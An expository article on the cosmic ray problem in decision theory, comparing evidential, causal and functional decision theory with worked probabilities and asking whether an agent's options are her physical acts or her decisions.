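# The cosmic ray problem in decision theory: how the way a problem is written down changes the answer

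## The problem and the theories it tests

The cosmic ray problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose when she is unsure of the outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) present it in *Functional Decision Theory* as one of nine dilemmas for comparing three rules of choice. An agent must decide whether to take $1 or $100. There is a minute chance that a cosmic ray makes her "do the opposite of what she would have done otherwise". If she learns that this has happened, she needs a $1,000 hospital check-up.

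The obvious answer is to take the $100, and Yudkowsky and Soares think it is right. They devised the problem because they believed that an agent who follows evidential decision theory, one of the two established rules, can end up taking the $1. Money stands for utility throughout, so each extra dollar is worth the same to the agent, and she cares about nothing else in the outcome.

### Where the dilemma came from

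Critics of evidential decision theory had long relied on the smoking lesion problem, in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, so smoking is a sign of cancer but not a cause of it. An agent who follows the evidential rule gives up smoking, even though this does nothing for her health. Yudkowsky and Soares disliked the example because, if everyone around her followed the same rule, nobody would smoke, so smoking would not be correlated with the lesion and her belief that it is would be false. They advised philosophers to abandon the case and offered others they considered less contrived, including the cosmic ray problem.

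Yudkowsky and Soares designed the problem to answer a defence of the evidential rule. Under that rule, an agent who is certain that she will take $1 cannot assess taking the $100. Defenders reply that no realistic agent is so certain, since a cosmic ray could always change what she does. In the dilemma, the agent allows for such a strike, and a strike is expensive. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the evidential rule goes wrong because it preserves every correlation between an agent's action and the world, including correlations that no mechanism sustains.

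An earlier form of the idea appears in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), a paper on what a full theory of good decisions for artificial agents would require. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that is almost certain to take an inferior action and will take the best one only if cosmic rays hit it. If it takes the best action, then the rays have compromised it, and it would pay a significant sum to be reset. Once the agent counts that sum against the best action, the inferior one may look better. Soares and Fallenstein give no figures and conclude only that evidential reasoning might pick the wrong action.

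The 2017 version adds the figures and replaces the reset, which the agent would want to buy, with a check-up that she has to pay for. Soares and Fallenstein stipulate at the outset that their agent will almost certainly choose badly, whereas the later dilemma doesn't say what the agent expects of herself. Yudkowsky and Soares introduce that expectation only when they work out what she will do.

### Conditional probability

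The evidential rule rests on conditional probability, which is the probability of one thing on the supposition that another is true. An exercise in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* supplies convenient numbers. A forecaster gives probability 0.3 to snow, 0.6 to wind and 0.2 to both together. To find the probability of snow given wind, she sets aside every possibility without wind and works out what share of the remainder has snow in it:

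P(snow | wind) = P(snow and wind) / P(wind) = 0.2 / 0.6 ≈ 0.33

The order matters, because the probability of wind given snow is 0.2 / 0.3, or about 0.67, which is twice the probability of snow given wind. The formula is undefined if the condition has probability zero, because it would mean dividing by zero.

Two events are probabilistically independent when supposing that one occurs leaves the probability of the other unchanged. Snow and wind are not quite independent here, because supposing there is wind raises the probability of snow from 0.3 to 0.33. This increase describes the forecaster's beliefs, and her numbers would be the same whether the wind brought the snow or a weather front brought both.

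### Three ways to rate an option

Under all the theories tested here, an agent should maximise expected utility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* defines as a probability-weighted average of the utilities of an act's possible outcomes. In the entry's example, a student is 90% confident of passing an exam if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. She assigns a utility of 1 to studying and passing, −8 to studying and failing, 5 to passing without studying, and −2 to failing without studying. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study. All the theories give this answer, because studying is a cause of passing as well as a sign of it. They differ in which probabilities they use when what an act indicates differs from what it causes.

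Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses ordinary conditional probabilities. In the notation of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a later defence of functional decision theory, a is an option, s is a possible state of the world and u(a, s) is the utility of the outcome that the two produce together:

EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) · u(a, s), summed over all states s

To evaluate an option, the agent supposes that she takes it, works out how probable each outcome is given that supposition and her beliefs, and averages the outcomes' utilities, weighted by those probabilities. The best option is the one she would be most pleased to learn she had taken. Richard Jeffrey gave the classical account of the theory in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the agent does not consider options to which she gives probability zero.

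Causal decision theory (CDT) supposes an intervention that makes the agent take an option, instead of supposing only that she takes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the difference with a coin of unknown bias. Suppose, for example, that the coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, with equal probability. If the first toss lands heads, that is good evidence for the 90% coin, and the probability of heads on the next toss rises from 0.5 to 0.82. But if someone lays the coin on the table heads up, she learns nothing about its bias, and the probability for the next toss stays at 0.5. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(X = x) for setting a variable by hand like this.

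Soares and Fallenstein describe the procedure for a decision. Draw a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Find the node for the agent's action, cut the arrows that lead into it from its causes, give it the chosen value, and work out the consequences along the arrows that lead out. Whatever does not lie downstream keeps the probability it had. CDT then rates an option by

EU(a) = Σ P(s | do(Act = a)) · u(a, s)

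This is one of several formulations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Stalnaker proposed an early one in a letter to David Lewis in 1972, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in print in 1978. The formulations agree wherever their background assumptions hold.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the contrast with the same two sums of money. If we learn that an agent took a $1 bill and left a $100 bill behind, we can reasonably infer that she probably had a reason. Perhaps a strange man nearby is buying $1 bills for $1,000. But we can't use that inference to work out what would have happened if she had taken the $1 in the world as it actually was, where she would just have been poorer.

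Functional decision theory (FDT) is Yudkowsky and Soares's own proposal. It keeps the method of intervention and moves the point at which the agent intervenes, from her physical action to the output of the procedure by which she decides. *Cheating Death in Damascus* puts it in a slogan: "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." If F stands for the output of the procedure, the formula is

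EU(a) = Σ P(s | do(F = a)) · u(a, s)

The change matters when something else in the world runs or predicts the same procedure. Suppose two agents who reason exactly alike sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A CDT agent defects, since her choice cannot affect her twin's and defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does. An EDT agent cooperates because her cooperation is evidence that her twin cooperates too. An FDT agent also cooperates, but her reason is that the same procedure determines both choices, so a different output would change both. The FDT agent still smokes in the lesion story, because the cancer does not depend on her procedure.

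FDT has a gap that its inventors, Yudkowsky and Soares, acknowledge. It requires supposing that a procedure gives a different answer from the one it actually gives for the same inputs, which is logically impossible. Schwarz objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* that they do not explain how to calculate probabilities under such a supposition. The gap matters little in the cosmic ray problem, because nobody in the story copies or predicts the agent, and a change in her output affects the world only through her own actions.

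### Notation and default assumptions

A ray that makes someone do the opposite of what she would have done separates two things that most decision problems treat as one. D is the decision, what the agent's reasoning settles on, and it is either $1 or $100. A is the act, the sum that she physically takes. R records the strike: R = 1 if a ray flips the decision and R = 0 if none does. Without a strike A equals D, and with one A is the other sum. The probability of a strike is ε, a very small number such as one in a million. The agent's self-belief, q, is the probability that she gives, before choosing, to deciding on $100. K is the cost of the check-up, $1,000 in the original. Her utility is then

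U = A − K·R

with A in dollars.

Three default assumptions complete the set-up. Strikes are independent of the decision, so the probability of one is ε whatever she decides. A ray therefore turns a decision for $1 into an act of taking $100 exactly as readily as it does the reverse. And the agent always notices a strike, which is why the formula charges her K every time R = 1. With K at $1,000, there are four possible cases:

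| Decision D | Strike R | Act A | Utility U | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0 | $100 | 100 | q(1 − ε) |
| $100 | 1 | $1 | −999 | qε |
| $1 | 0 | $1 | 1 | (1 − q)(1 − ε) |
| $1 | 1 | $100 | −900 | (1 − q)ε |

In the causal graph, arrows run from D and R to A, and from A and R to U. Intervening to set A removes both arrows into it, so R keeps its probability ε. Conditioning on A leaves the arrows in place, so learning which act occurred can change the probability of a strike.

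### The original verdicts and what they leave open

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine three agents facing the problem. Eve follows EDT, Carl follows CDT and Fiona follows FDT. Eve believes that she almost always takes the $1, and she takes it because she would see taking the $100 as a sign that a ray had struck. Carl and Fiona take the $100. Even if they are told that, by statistical happenstance, they take the $100 only when a ray hits them, they ignore the warning and take the money, which proves the warning false. What Eve's choice shows about EDT is still disputed, as is the rest of the case against the theory. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, reject EDT but write that "its flaws are not fully understood".

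The verdict on Eve also depends on details that the story does not fix, and the default assumptions above settle only some of them, by stipulation:

- Is her option the decision D or the act A? In Yudkowsky and Soares's formula for EDT the agent conditions on a variable called ACT, which they describe as her action. Once a ray can come between deciding and acting, someone has to say which of the two she is choosing.
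- Does a ray strike equally often whichever way she has decided? The dilemma gives the probability of a strike only as "vanishingly small", with no word on whether it varies with the decision.
- How does she find out? A woman who decided on $1 and sees $100 in her hand has her evidence at once, provided that she remembers what she decided. The original charges her only if she learns of the strike.
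- What is q, and where does she get it? Eve's reasoning starts from the belief that she almost always takes $1. Yudkowsky and Soares remark that their formula for EDT does not address how an agent arrives at consistent beliefs about her own actions.
- How small is ε compared with q? Both can be tiny, and an agent who thinks it very unlikely that she will decide on $100 may think a strike more unlikely still, or less.

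## If the option is the physical act

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about Eve works if her option is A, the sum she physically takes. Eve then compares what she should expect if $100 ends up in her hand with what she should expect if $1 does. (Readers who take the option to be what she tries to take, as shminux (2018) does in *Decisions are not about changing the world*, find no trap.)

### The argument in words

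In Eve's model of the world, she almost always takes the $1, so if she takes the $100, a ray must have hit her. A hit means a $1,000 check-up, which would leave her $900 down. She therefore takes the $1. This makes her model correct, because she takes the $100 only when a ray hits her, and then she does lose $900.

Most of this is simple arithmetic, but the step from "she almost always takes $1" to "whenever she takes $100, it's because she's been hit by cosmic rays" is doubtful. Under the default assumptions, Eve ends up with $100 if she decides on $100 and no ray interferes, or if she decides on $1 and a ray reverses her decision. If she almost always takes the $1, both are rare. But we can't infer from this which is rarer, and her choice depends on which is rarer.

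### The chance that a ray is behind the $100

Suppose the strike probability is ε = 0.001 and the agent thinks it 1% likely that she will decide on $100, so q = 0.01. If everything happens exactly as often as she expects over a million occasions, she decides on $100 on 10,000 of them, and rays reverse 10 of those decisions. On the other 990,000 she decides on $1, and rays reverse 990. She therefore takes the $100 on 9,990 + 990 = 10,980 occasions, and a ray is responsible for 990 of them, or about 9%. Although she takes the $1 almost 99% of the time, when she does take the $100 it is far more likely that she decided to than that a ray reversed her decision.

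Bayes' rule gives the answer for any values of ε and q. Under the rule, the probability of a cause given its effect is the probability that both occur, divided by the total probability of the effect. For the two acts:

P(R = 1 | A = $100) = (1 − q)ε / [(1 − q)ε + q(1 − ε)]

P(R = 1 | A = $1) = qε / [qε + (1 − q)(1 − ε)]

In the first formula, the numerator is the probability that she decides on $1 and a ray reverses it. The denominator adds the probability of the other way she could end up with $100. When ε and q are both small, the fraction is close to ε / (ε + q), so it depends on the ratio of q to ε. The probability of a strike, given that she ends up with $100, is one half if q equals ε and about 1% if q is a hundred times ε.

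The expected utility of each act is the sum of money minus the expected cost of the check-up:

EU(A = $100) = 100 − K · P(R = 1 | A = $100)

EU(A = $1) = 1 − K · P(R = 1 | A = $1)

With ε = 0.001 and K = $1,000, the results are as follows.

| Self-belief q | Chance of a strike given $100 | EU of taking $100 | Chance of a strike given $1 | EU of taking $1 | EDT's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
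| 0 | 1 | −900 | 0 | 1 | $1 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | −400 | 0.000001 | 1.00 | $1 |
| 0.01 | 0.090 | 9.84 | 0.00001 | 0.99 | $100 |
| 0.1 | 0.0089 | 91.07 | 0.00011 | 0.89 | $100 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 99 | 0.001 | 0 | $100 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 1 | −999 | $100 |

The top row shows Eve as Yudkowsky and Soares describe her, with the same loss of $900. She is certain that she will decide on $1, but EDT can still assess taking the $100 because a ray might make her take it, so its probability is not zero. The dilemma was meant to answer this defence of EDT. The ray prevents a division by zero, but EDT then assesses the $100 by averaging only over cases in which she needs a check-up. Soares and Fallenstein's earlier agent, which takes the best action only if rays hit it, belongs in the same row.

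If the ray is the only exception to Eve's habit of taking the $1, q is 0 and the argument works. But "almost always" also allows other exceptions. The agent with q = 0.01 almost always takes the $1 by any ordinary standard, and under EDT she should take the $100.

Eve is less likely to go wrong if cosmic ray strikes are rarer. If ε is one in a million and q stays at 0.01, the chance of a strike given that she takes the $100 drops to about one in 10,000, and taking the $100 has an expected utility of $99.90. Eve goes wrong only if her probability of deciding on $100 is small even compared with the "vanishingly small" chance of a strike.

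### Where the choice switches

Yudkowsky and Soares give no figure for how sure of herself Eve has to be, but one follows from the two expected utilities. She is indifferent when they are equal, which means

99 = K · [P(R = 1 | A = $100) − P(R = 1 | A = $1)]

The left side is the extra money she gets by taking the larger sum. The right side is the extra check-up cost that she associates with it. Near the switching point the second probability is roughly qε, which is tiny, so we can drop it. The condition becomes

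P(R = 1 | A = $100) ≈ 99 / K

With K at $1,000, Eve puts up with a chance of a strike of up to 9.9% and refuses the $100 above that. To turn this into a condition on q, replace the left side with its approximation for small ε and q:

ε / (ε + q) ≈ 99 / K

Solving for q gives the switching point:

q* ≈ ε(K − 99) / 99

For K = $1,000, this threshold is 901/99 times ε, or about 9.1ε. An EDT agent takes the $100 if she thinks she is more than about nine times as likely to decide on $100 as to be hit by a ray, and otherwise she takes the $1. When ε is 0.001, the threshold is a q of about 0.009, which is why the table changes from $1 to $100 between its second and third rows. When ε is one in a million, the threshold is about nine in a million. An agent who gave herself one chance in 100,000 of deciding on $100 would then be just above the threshold and would take the $100.

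The switching point rises almost in proportion to the cost of the check-up. It is about 100ε at $10,000 and about 10,100ε at $1,000,000. At the higher cost, an agent who is slightly more than 99% sure of deciding on $1 would take the $1 even if the chance of a ray were only one in a million. So an agent needs absurdly extreme beliefs about itself to fall into the trap at the original price, but not at a high enough price.

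The trap disappears if the check-up costs $99 or less. The $100 looks worst to an agent with q = 0, who is sure that if she takes it, a ray will have caused her to. She expects 100 − K from the $100 and $1 from the alternative. If the check-up costs $50, she compares $50 with $1 and takes the $100, even though she is sure she will have to go to hospital. At exactly $99 she is indifferent, and any doubt about her own choice tips her towards the $100. The trap therefore requires a check-up that costs more than the difference between the two sums. The same condition applies in Soares and Fallenstein's case, where the loss from the reset has to exceed the difference in value between the two actions.

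The $99 difference also explains why the switching point is so close to zero. If both options paid $100, in different envelopes, and a ray still made the agent take the envelope she had decided against, the situation would be symmetrical. An EDT agent would then take whichever envelope she thought herself more likely to choose, switching at q = 0.5. Her preference for the larger sum lowers the switching point to below 0.01 when ε is 0.001.

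### Why her expectations matter so much

Yudkowsky and Soares describe Eve's choices as "at the mercy of her priors", the probabilities she starts with. They first make the point about Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. There, an agent can take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box containing $1,000. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if a predictor, who is right 99% of the time, predicted that she would take it alone. Otherwise it is empty. Her expected utility is $990,000 conditional on taking one box and $11,000 conditional on taking both.

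These figures are the same whether she thinks she is 1% or 99% likely to take one box. Her estimate makes a difference only at 0 and 1, where one of the options has zero probability and drops out of the comparison. In the cosmic ray problem, her estimate can make a difference over a range of values.

The contrast arises because the two problems stipulate different probabilities. Newcomb's problem gives the probability that the prediction fits the act, whichever act it is, which is what EDT needs. The cosmic ray problem gives ε, the probability of a strike before anyone knows which act has occurred. To get the probability of a strike once the act is known, the agent has to combine ε with q, which the problem doesn't specify.

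In a 2019 discussion of betting arguments against CDT on the AI Alignment Forum, the commenter Diffractor gave a numerical version of a similar case. An agent chooses between a left path worth 0 and a right path worth −10, and being hit by a ray lowers its payoff by 1,000. The agent rarely goes right unless a ray has hit it, so its expected payoff conditional on going right is −1,010. A causal calculation values going right at −10. Both calculations favour the left path because, in this example, the path the agent rarely takes is also the worse one.

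Diffractor then added a bet in which the agent pays 1 upfront and receives 12 if it goes right without a strike. On the causal calculation, going right with the bet is worth −10 − 1 + 12 = 1, which beats going left. But if going right is now the best thing to do, the agent no longer has any reason to expect that it would go right only if a ray struck it. The bet has therefore changed the chance of a strike given that the agent goes right, and the figure of −1,010 is no longer justified.

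Abram Demski, who had written the post under discussion, answered that the example lacked a probability for the ray. He proposed a probability of one in a million for the ray and one in a billion for the agent going right as a random trial, which let him treat a strike as almost certain if the agent went right. In the dollar version, those numbers make ε a thousand times larger than q, so the chance of a strike given that the agent takes the $100 is 0.999. Taking the $100 then has an expected utility of −$899, against about $1 for the alternative, so EDT chooses the $1. Demski had to choose the ratio himself because the description of the two paths didn't determine it.

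### Two beliefs that come true

If Eve is certain she will decide on $1, the top row of the table applies. EDT recommends the $1, and she decides on it. If she is instead certain she will decide on $100, the bottom row applies. Finding $1 in her hand would then mean that a ray had reversed her decision, at a total cost of $999, while finding $100 would be a sign that nothing had gone wrong, so she decides on the $100. Both beliefs are self-confirming, because in each case she decides as she expected to.

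The two agents have the same theory, preferences and opinion about rays, and neither will find anything in her own record to correct. If they look back over many rounds of the game, the first will see that she needed a check-up every time she got $100, and the second will see that she needed one every time she got $1.

Beliefs in between don't confirm themselves in this way. The agent with q = 0.01 in the table is 99% sure that she will decide on $1, and because of that belief EDT leads her to decide on $100. A reply to Diffractor objected that when an agent like this is very confident of going left but goes right, the fault is in its model of the world, not in EDT. That objection doesn't apply to Eve at q = 0, because her forecast is correct. This is the dilemma's advantage over the smoking lesion, where Yudkowsky and Soares conceded that Eve's beliefs would be false in a population of agents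 like her. It remains open how she came to hold one of the accurate beliefs and not the other.

The two beliefs are far from equal in what they earn. Take 1,000 rounds with ε = 0.001 and exactly one strike:

- The agent who believes that she will take $1 collects $1 on 999 rounds. On the remaining round she gets $100 and pays $1,000. Her total is 999 − 900 = $99, or about $0.10 a round.
- The agent who believes that she will take $100 collects $99,900 on 999 rounds. On the remaining round she gets $1 and pays $1,000. Her total is 99,900 − 999 = $98,901, or about $98.90 a round.

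Each of them pays for one check-up. Eve turns down the $100 for fear of the hospital, but she goes there exactly as often as the agent who accepts it, because rays strike at the same rate whatever she decides. In the round when a ray strikes, her caution changes only how much money she is holding when she learns of it. In each of the other 999 rounds, it costs her $99.

The top row also gives taking the $1 an expected utility of $1, but Eve averages only ten cents. Conditioning on A = $1 leaves out the rounds in which a ray makes her take the $100 and she ends up with a hospital bill, and those rounds still happen to an agent who has decided on $1. The $1 in the table is what she can expect once she knows she has taken the $1, which she doesn't yet know when she decides.

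### What CDT makes of the same act

Carl, who follows CDT, can treat the physical act as his option and avoid all this. An intervention on A leaves the probability of a strike at ε, so the two expected utilities are

EU(do(A = $100)) = 100 − 1,000ε

EU(do(A = $1)) = 1 − 1,000ε

At ε = 0.001 these come to $99 and $0. Both include the same expected cost for the check-up, so taking the $100 is always $99 better, however common the rays are and however much the hospital charges.

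Self-belief, q, doesn't affect Carl's result. In Eve's calculation, q matters only through the probability of a strike given the act. Carl instead uses the unconditional probability of a strike, which doesn't involve q. Isaacs and Levinstein make the general point that EDT weights the factors upstream of an act by their probability given the act, while CDT weights them by their unconditional probability.

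Carl's two figures also appear in the table, in the row for q = 0.5. An agent who thinks she is equally likely to decide on either sum learns nothing about rays from seeing which one she has taken, because a reversal is equally likely to produce either. For her the act and the strike are probabilistically independent, so conditioning gives the same result as intervening. At any other value of q the two are correlated, although neither act causes a strike. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* introduces the split between the theories with the requirement that the states in any table of acts and states be independent of the acts. The occurrence of a ray meets this requirement if the independence required is causal, but generally fails it if the independence required is probabilistic.

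When Carl sets A to $100 by hand, his calculation includes some situations in which he had decided on $100, a ray strikes, and he takes the $100 anyway. This can't happen in the story, because a ray makes the agent do the opposite of what she decided. Including these situations does no harm here, since the formula U = A − K·R subtracts K for a strike whether or not the act matches the decision.

Suppose, however, that the check-up is due whenever the act differs from the decision. In the story itself this is the same condition, because the two differ when a ray strikes and at no other time. Under an intervention on A they come apart. D lies upstream of A and keeps its probability, so setting A to $100 produces a mismatch whenever Carl had decided on $1, which has probability 1 − q. His expected utilities become

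EU(do(A = $100)) = 100 − 1,000(1 − q)

EU(do(A = $1)) = 1 − 1,000q

If Carl is certain that he will decide on the $1, taking the $100 is now worth −$900 to him and taking the $1 is worth $1, the same as for Eve, so he takes the $1. He switches to the $100 only when q, his probability that he will decide on the $100, rises above about 0.45, so he is easier to trap into taking the $1 than she is. In Yudkowsky and Soares's wording, the bill depends on the ray, and Carl then takes the $100 whatever he expects to decide.

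## If the option is the decision

Eve's trouble comes from rating A, the sum that ends up in her hand. She could instead rate D, the sum her reasoning settles on before any ray interferes. For each sum, she then asks what to expect if she decides on it, given that a ray may reverse her decision. Under this encoding, EDT recommends the $100 unless she is completely certain that she will decide on the $1.

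### Listing the possible worlds

In *Decisions are not about changing the world*, shminux takes a cosmic ray strike to mean that the agent decides on one sum, tries to take it, ends up with the other and realises this afterwards. A woman who reaches for the $100 but finds $1 in her hand infers that a ray has hit her and goes for the check-up. shminux also points out that the story involves two probabilities, one of slipping from $100 to $1 and one of slipping from $1 to $100, and assumes they are equal.

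shminux's method needs no causal graph. It lists the possible worlds that go with each attempt, multiplies the utility of each world by its probability and adds up the results. Each decision has two worlds, one with a strike and one without. With the check-up included, the totals are

EU(D = $100) = (1 − ε) · 100 + ε · (1 − 1,000) = 100 − 1,099ε

EU(D = $1) = (1 − ε) · 1 + ε · (100 − 1,000) = 1 − 901ε

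The first total exceeds the second by 99(1 − 2ε), so deciding on the $100 is better whenever ε is below one half. shminux gives the same threshold. The commenter quanticle made a table of these worlds that keeps the $1,000, and also got one half.

The price of the check-up has no effect on the threshold. A strike is equally likely after either decision, so the expected bill is Kε in both lines and cancels when we subtract them. In the previous encoding, by contrast, a costlier check-up made the trap wider. An agent who rates her decisions would decide on the $100 even if the hospital charged $1,000,000.

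At ε = 0.001 the two totals are $98.90 and $0.10, matching what the two agents with self-confirming beliefs earned per round. Unlike rating the act, rating the decision therefore gives the agent a correct forecast of what she will earn by deciding that way.

shminux holds that nobody changes the world by deciding, and that to make a decision is to discover which possible world one lives in. That is about as close as a view can come to treating a choice purely as news, which is what critics accuse EDT of doing. It still favours the $100, because here the news concerns what the agent attempts.

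### Why her expectations drop out

Self-belief, q, made all the difference when Eve rated the act. To see what happens to it now, apply the definition of conditional probability to the decision. The chance that she decides on $100 and a ray strikes is qε, and the chance that she decides on $100 is q, so

P(R = 1 | D = $100) = qε / q = ε

P(R = 1 | D = $1) = (1 − q)ε / (1 − q) = ε

In each line q cancels. Her decision carries no information about the ray, because the default assumptions make strikes independent of it.

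In the earlier example of a million occasions, cosmic rays reversed one decision in a thousand, whichever sum she had decided to take. When we sorted the occasions by act, the 990 reversed decisions for $1 counted against taking the $100, because she had taken the $100 when she needed the hospital. If we sort them by decision instead, they count against deciding to take the $1.

The exception is an agent who is certain she won't decide on the $100 (q = 0). The first line then divides zero by zero, so EDT cannot rate that decision. The ray prevented this when she rated the act, because it could make her take the $100, but it cannot make her decide to take it. She still takes the $1, but now because the $100 is missing from her comparison, as it was in the simpler case that the cosmic ray was meant to improve on.

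A commenter on shminux's post compared the cosmic ray problem with a difficulty for agents that know their own source code. Such an agent could choose the action with the highest expected utility conditional on its source code outputting that action. It could get its probabilities from a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. The commenter warned that these probabilities are undefined for very rare events. Rating the decision removes the misleading evidence about rays, but an agent may still have no reliable probabilities for a decision it regards as almost impossible.

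### What CDT and FDT make of the decision

No arrow runs into D in the causal graph, so an intervention on D has nothing to cut. Carl therefore gets the figures that Eve gets by conditioning:

EU(do(D = $100)) = 100 − 1,099ε

EU(do(D = $1)) = 1 − 901ε

Fiona intervenes on F, the output of her decision procedure, which lies just upstream of D and determines it. Setting F to $100 sets D to $100 and does not affect R, so her figures are the same again. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, each adding 6288 and 1048. A ray might hit one of them and change the number it displays, but the sum would still be 7336. In FDT the output of the agent's procedure is likewise a mathematical fact, so a ray can change which bill Fiona picks up without changing what her procedure outputs.

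Yudkowsky and Soares also state that the three theories must agree whenever the agent's act causes every correlation between it and the rest of the world, apart from its link to her own decision procedure. The physical act does not meet this condition, because it is correlated with the strike, which is one of its causes. If the option is the decision D instead, the condition holds, because D is correlated only with A and U, and both are effects of D.

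With ε and q both at 0.001, the encodings compare as follows.

| How the agent rates her options | Value of $100 | Value of $1 | Margin for $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on A | −400.00 | 1.00 | −401.00 |
| Conditioning on D | 98.90 | 0.10 | 98.80 |
| Intervening on D or F | 98.90 | 0.10 | 98.80 |
| Intervening on A | 99.00 | 0.00 | 99.00 |

The two margins at the bottom differ by 198ε because an intervention on A guarantees the agent the $100, whereas a decision for the $100 sometimes produces $1. If ε is one in a million, the difference is about a fiftieth of a cent.

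Fiona and Carl can disagree about what to do if rays are very common. If a ray reverses 60% of all decisions, deciding on the $100 is worth −$559.40 and deciding on the $1 is worth −$539.60, so Fiona decides on the $1, which is more likely to get her the $100. Carl, if he intervenes on his act, still finds that taking the $100 is $99 better. He is right that the larger sum is better to have, but his calculation doesn't show which decision is more likely to get it. In the original dilemma, Yudkowsky and Soares make the probability of a ray "vanishingly small", which is far too low for this disagreement to arise.

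Rating the decision also avoids the problem Carl had when the hospital charged for any mismatch between act and decision. When he intervenes on D, the act follows the decision unless a ray strikes, so a mismatch has probability ε, and both ways of wording the bill give the same answer.

### A policy chosen in advance

Suppose the agent adopts one of two rules before the problem arises, "decide on $100" or "decide on $1", and the rule then fixes D. Conditional on her adopting the rule for $100, a ray still strikes with probability ε, and her expected utility is 100 − 1,099ε. The rule for $1 gives 1 − 901ε, so she adopts the rule for $100, which is better by the same margin as before.

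A policy in the usual sense specifies what an agent will do given each thing she might observe. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that rates policies, but note that the choice of version makes no difference in the dilemmas of their paper. In the cosmic ray problem the agent observes nothing before she chooses, so a policy covers only one situation.

Some defenders of EDT emphasize choosing policies early. *Naturalized induction*, a forum post broadly sympathetic to the theory, claims that EDT advises an agent to modify itself immediately to become updateless, which means choosing policies as if it had not yet made its observations. Updatelessness doesn't help Eve here, because she has no observation to set aside. Choosing a policy early helps her because the option she is rating is the adoption of a rule, and there is no gap between deciding to adopt the rule and adopting it in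 which a ray could strike.

That benefit depends on what "having a policy" means. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, extend both theories to agents that act many times, and find two natural ways to do so for EDT. An action-evidential agent treats only its next action as evidence, while a policy-evidential agent also treats its later actions as evidence. The two versions are identical when the agent has only one choice to make. Because the paper defines following a policy by the actions the agent takes, conditioning on the policy of taking $100 is then the same as conditioning on A = $100. An Eve who understood policies this way would be back in the trap. Everitt and colleagues also note that the environment may modify an agent's algorithm, so that the agent takes actions other than the ones it planned.

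With two rounds, their definition starts to help her. Suppose one rule governs both rounds, rays strike each round independently, and ε and q are both 0.001. Given that she takes the $100 in one round, the chance that a ray caused it is one half. Given that she takes it in both, either she adopted the rule for $100 or rays struck twice, and the chance that it was rays is only about one in a thousand. Taking the $100 twice then has an expected utility of about $198, against about $2 for taking the $1 twice. A longer series makes her acts more reliable evidence of her rule.

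### Why an agent might rate her decisions

One argument for this encoding is that the agent controls her decision but not the ray. Philosophers have defended the same conclusion for reasons unrelated to cosmic rays. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, argues that an agent's options are all and only the decisions she is presently able to make.

In one of Hedden's examples, a hiker named Jane comes to a fast creek that reaches to mid-thigh. Fording it would be best, because she could carry on without a detour. She is able to ford it, but she seriously doubts that she can. If fording the creek is one of her options, its expected utility is an average over cases in which she gets across. The cases in which she tries and fails have probability zero on the supposition that she fords it, so they don't affect the expected utility, even though they are exactly what she should worry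 about.

Eve's calculation has the same gap, because her figure of $1 leaves out the rounds in which her attempt fails because a ray reverses her. Rating the decision includes those rounds, and the figure falls to 1 − 901ε. Hedden states the argument with the evidential formula for expected utility but adds that it does not depend on using that formula rather than the causal one.

*Objects of Choice* (Schwarz 2020) describes a case in which treating acts as the options goes wrong under both EDT and CDT. You get a reward if you close your eyes unintentionally and a punishment if you close them intentionally. You can't make yourself close them unintentionally, so you sensibly decide to keep them open. If they then did close, it would most likely be by accident, and you would get the reward. Both theories therefore give closing your eyes a high expected utility, even though deciding to close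 them would earn you the punishment. The cosmic ray problem has the same structure, except that the accident there brings a bill instead of a reward. If this case shows that acts are the wrong things to evaluate, Eve's mistake may be in her list of options rather than in how she conditions on them.

Another of Schwarz's examples shows what is wrong with treating "taking the $100" as an option. You have two berries in front of you, a blueberry and a poisonous one, and you can't tell them apart. You would eat the blueberry if you picked the right berry, but you can't become certain that you will eat it just by deciding to. On one condition Schwarz considers, that means eating the blueberry is not an option for you. The agent in the cosmic ray problem faces a milder version of this. She will get the $100 if she decides on it and no ray is coming, or if she decides on the $1 and a ray is coming.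 She is nearly, but not completely, certain which decision would get her the $100.

### Objections and evidentialist replies

Yudkowsky and Soares's formula for EDT conditions on the agent's action. Soares and Fallenstein likewise describe the theory as conditioning on a sentence stating that the agent takes a given action. They ask what actions are available to an agent, but set that question aside to concentrate on how to evaluate the actions on a given list. If EDT is defined this way, someone who conditions on D has replaced the theory under attack with another one.

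Richard Jeffrey's account of options gives evidentialists a reply. In a passage that Hedden quotes, Jeffrey describes an option, to a first approximation, as a sentence that the agent can be sure is true if he wishes it to be. Because cosmic rays can reverse her choice, the agent in this problem can't be sure of making "I take the $100" true, so "I decide on the $100" is a far better candidate. Jeffrey also called options acts, as most people do, and the two descriptions pick out the same things unless something can come between deciding and acting, as cosmic rays can here.

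A deeper objection is that D gives the right answer only because it is where the agent's causal influence begins, so anyone who selects it has already used causal reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a rule that conditions on the output of the agent's decision procedure, and they class it as an evidential version of FDT. By their classification, an Eve who conditions on her output reasons somewhat more like Fiona.

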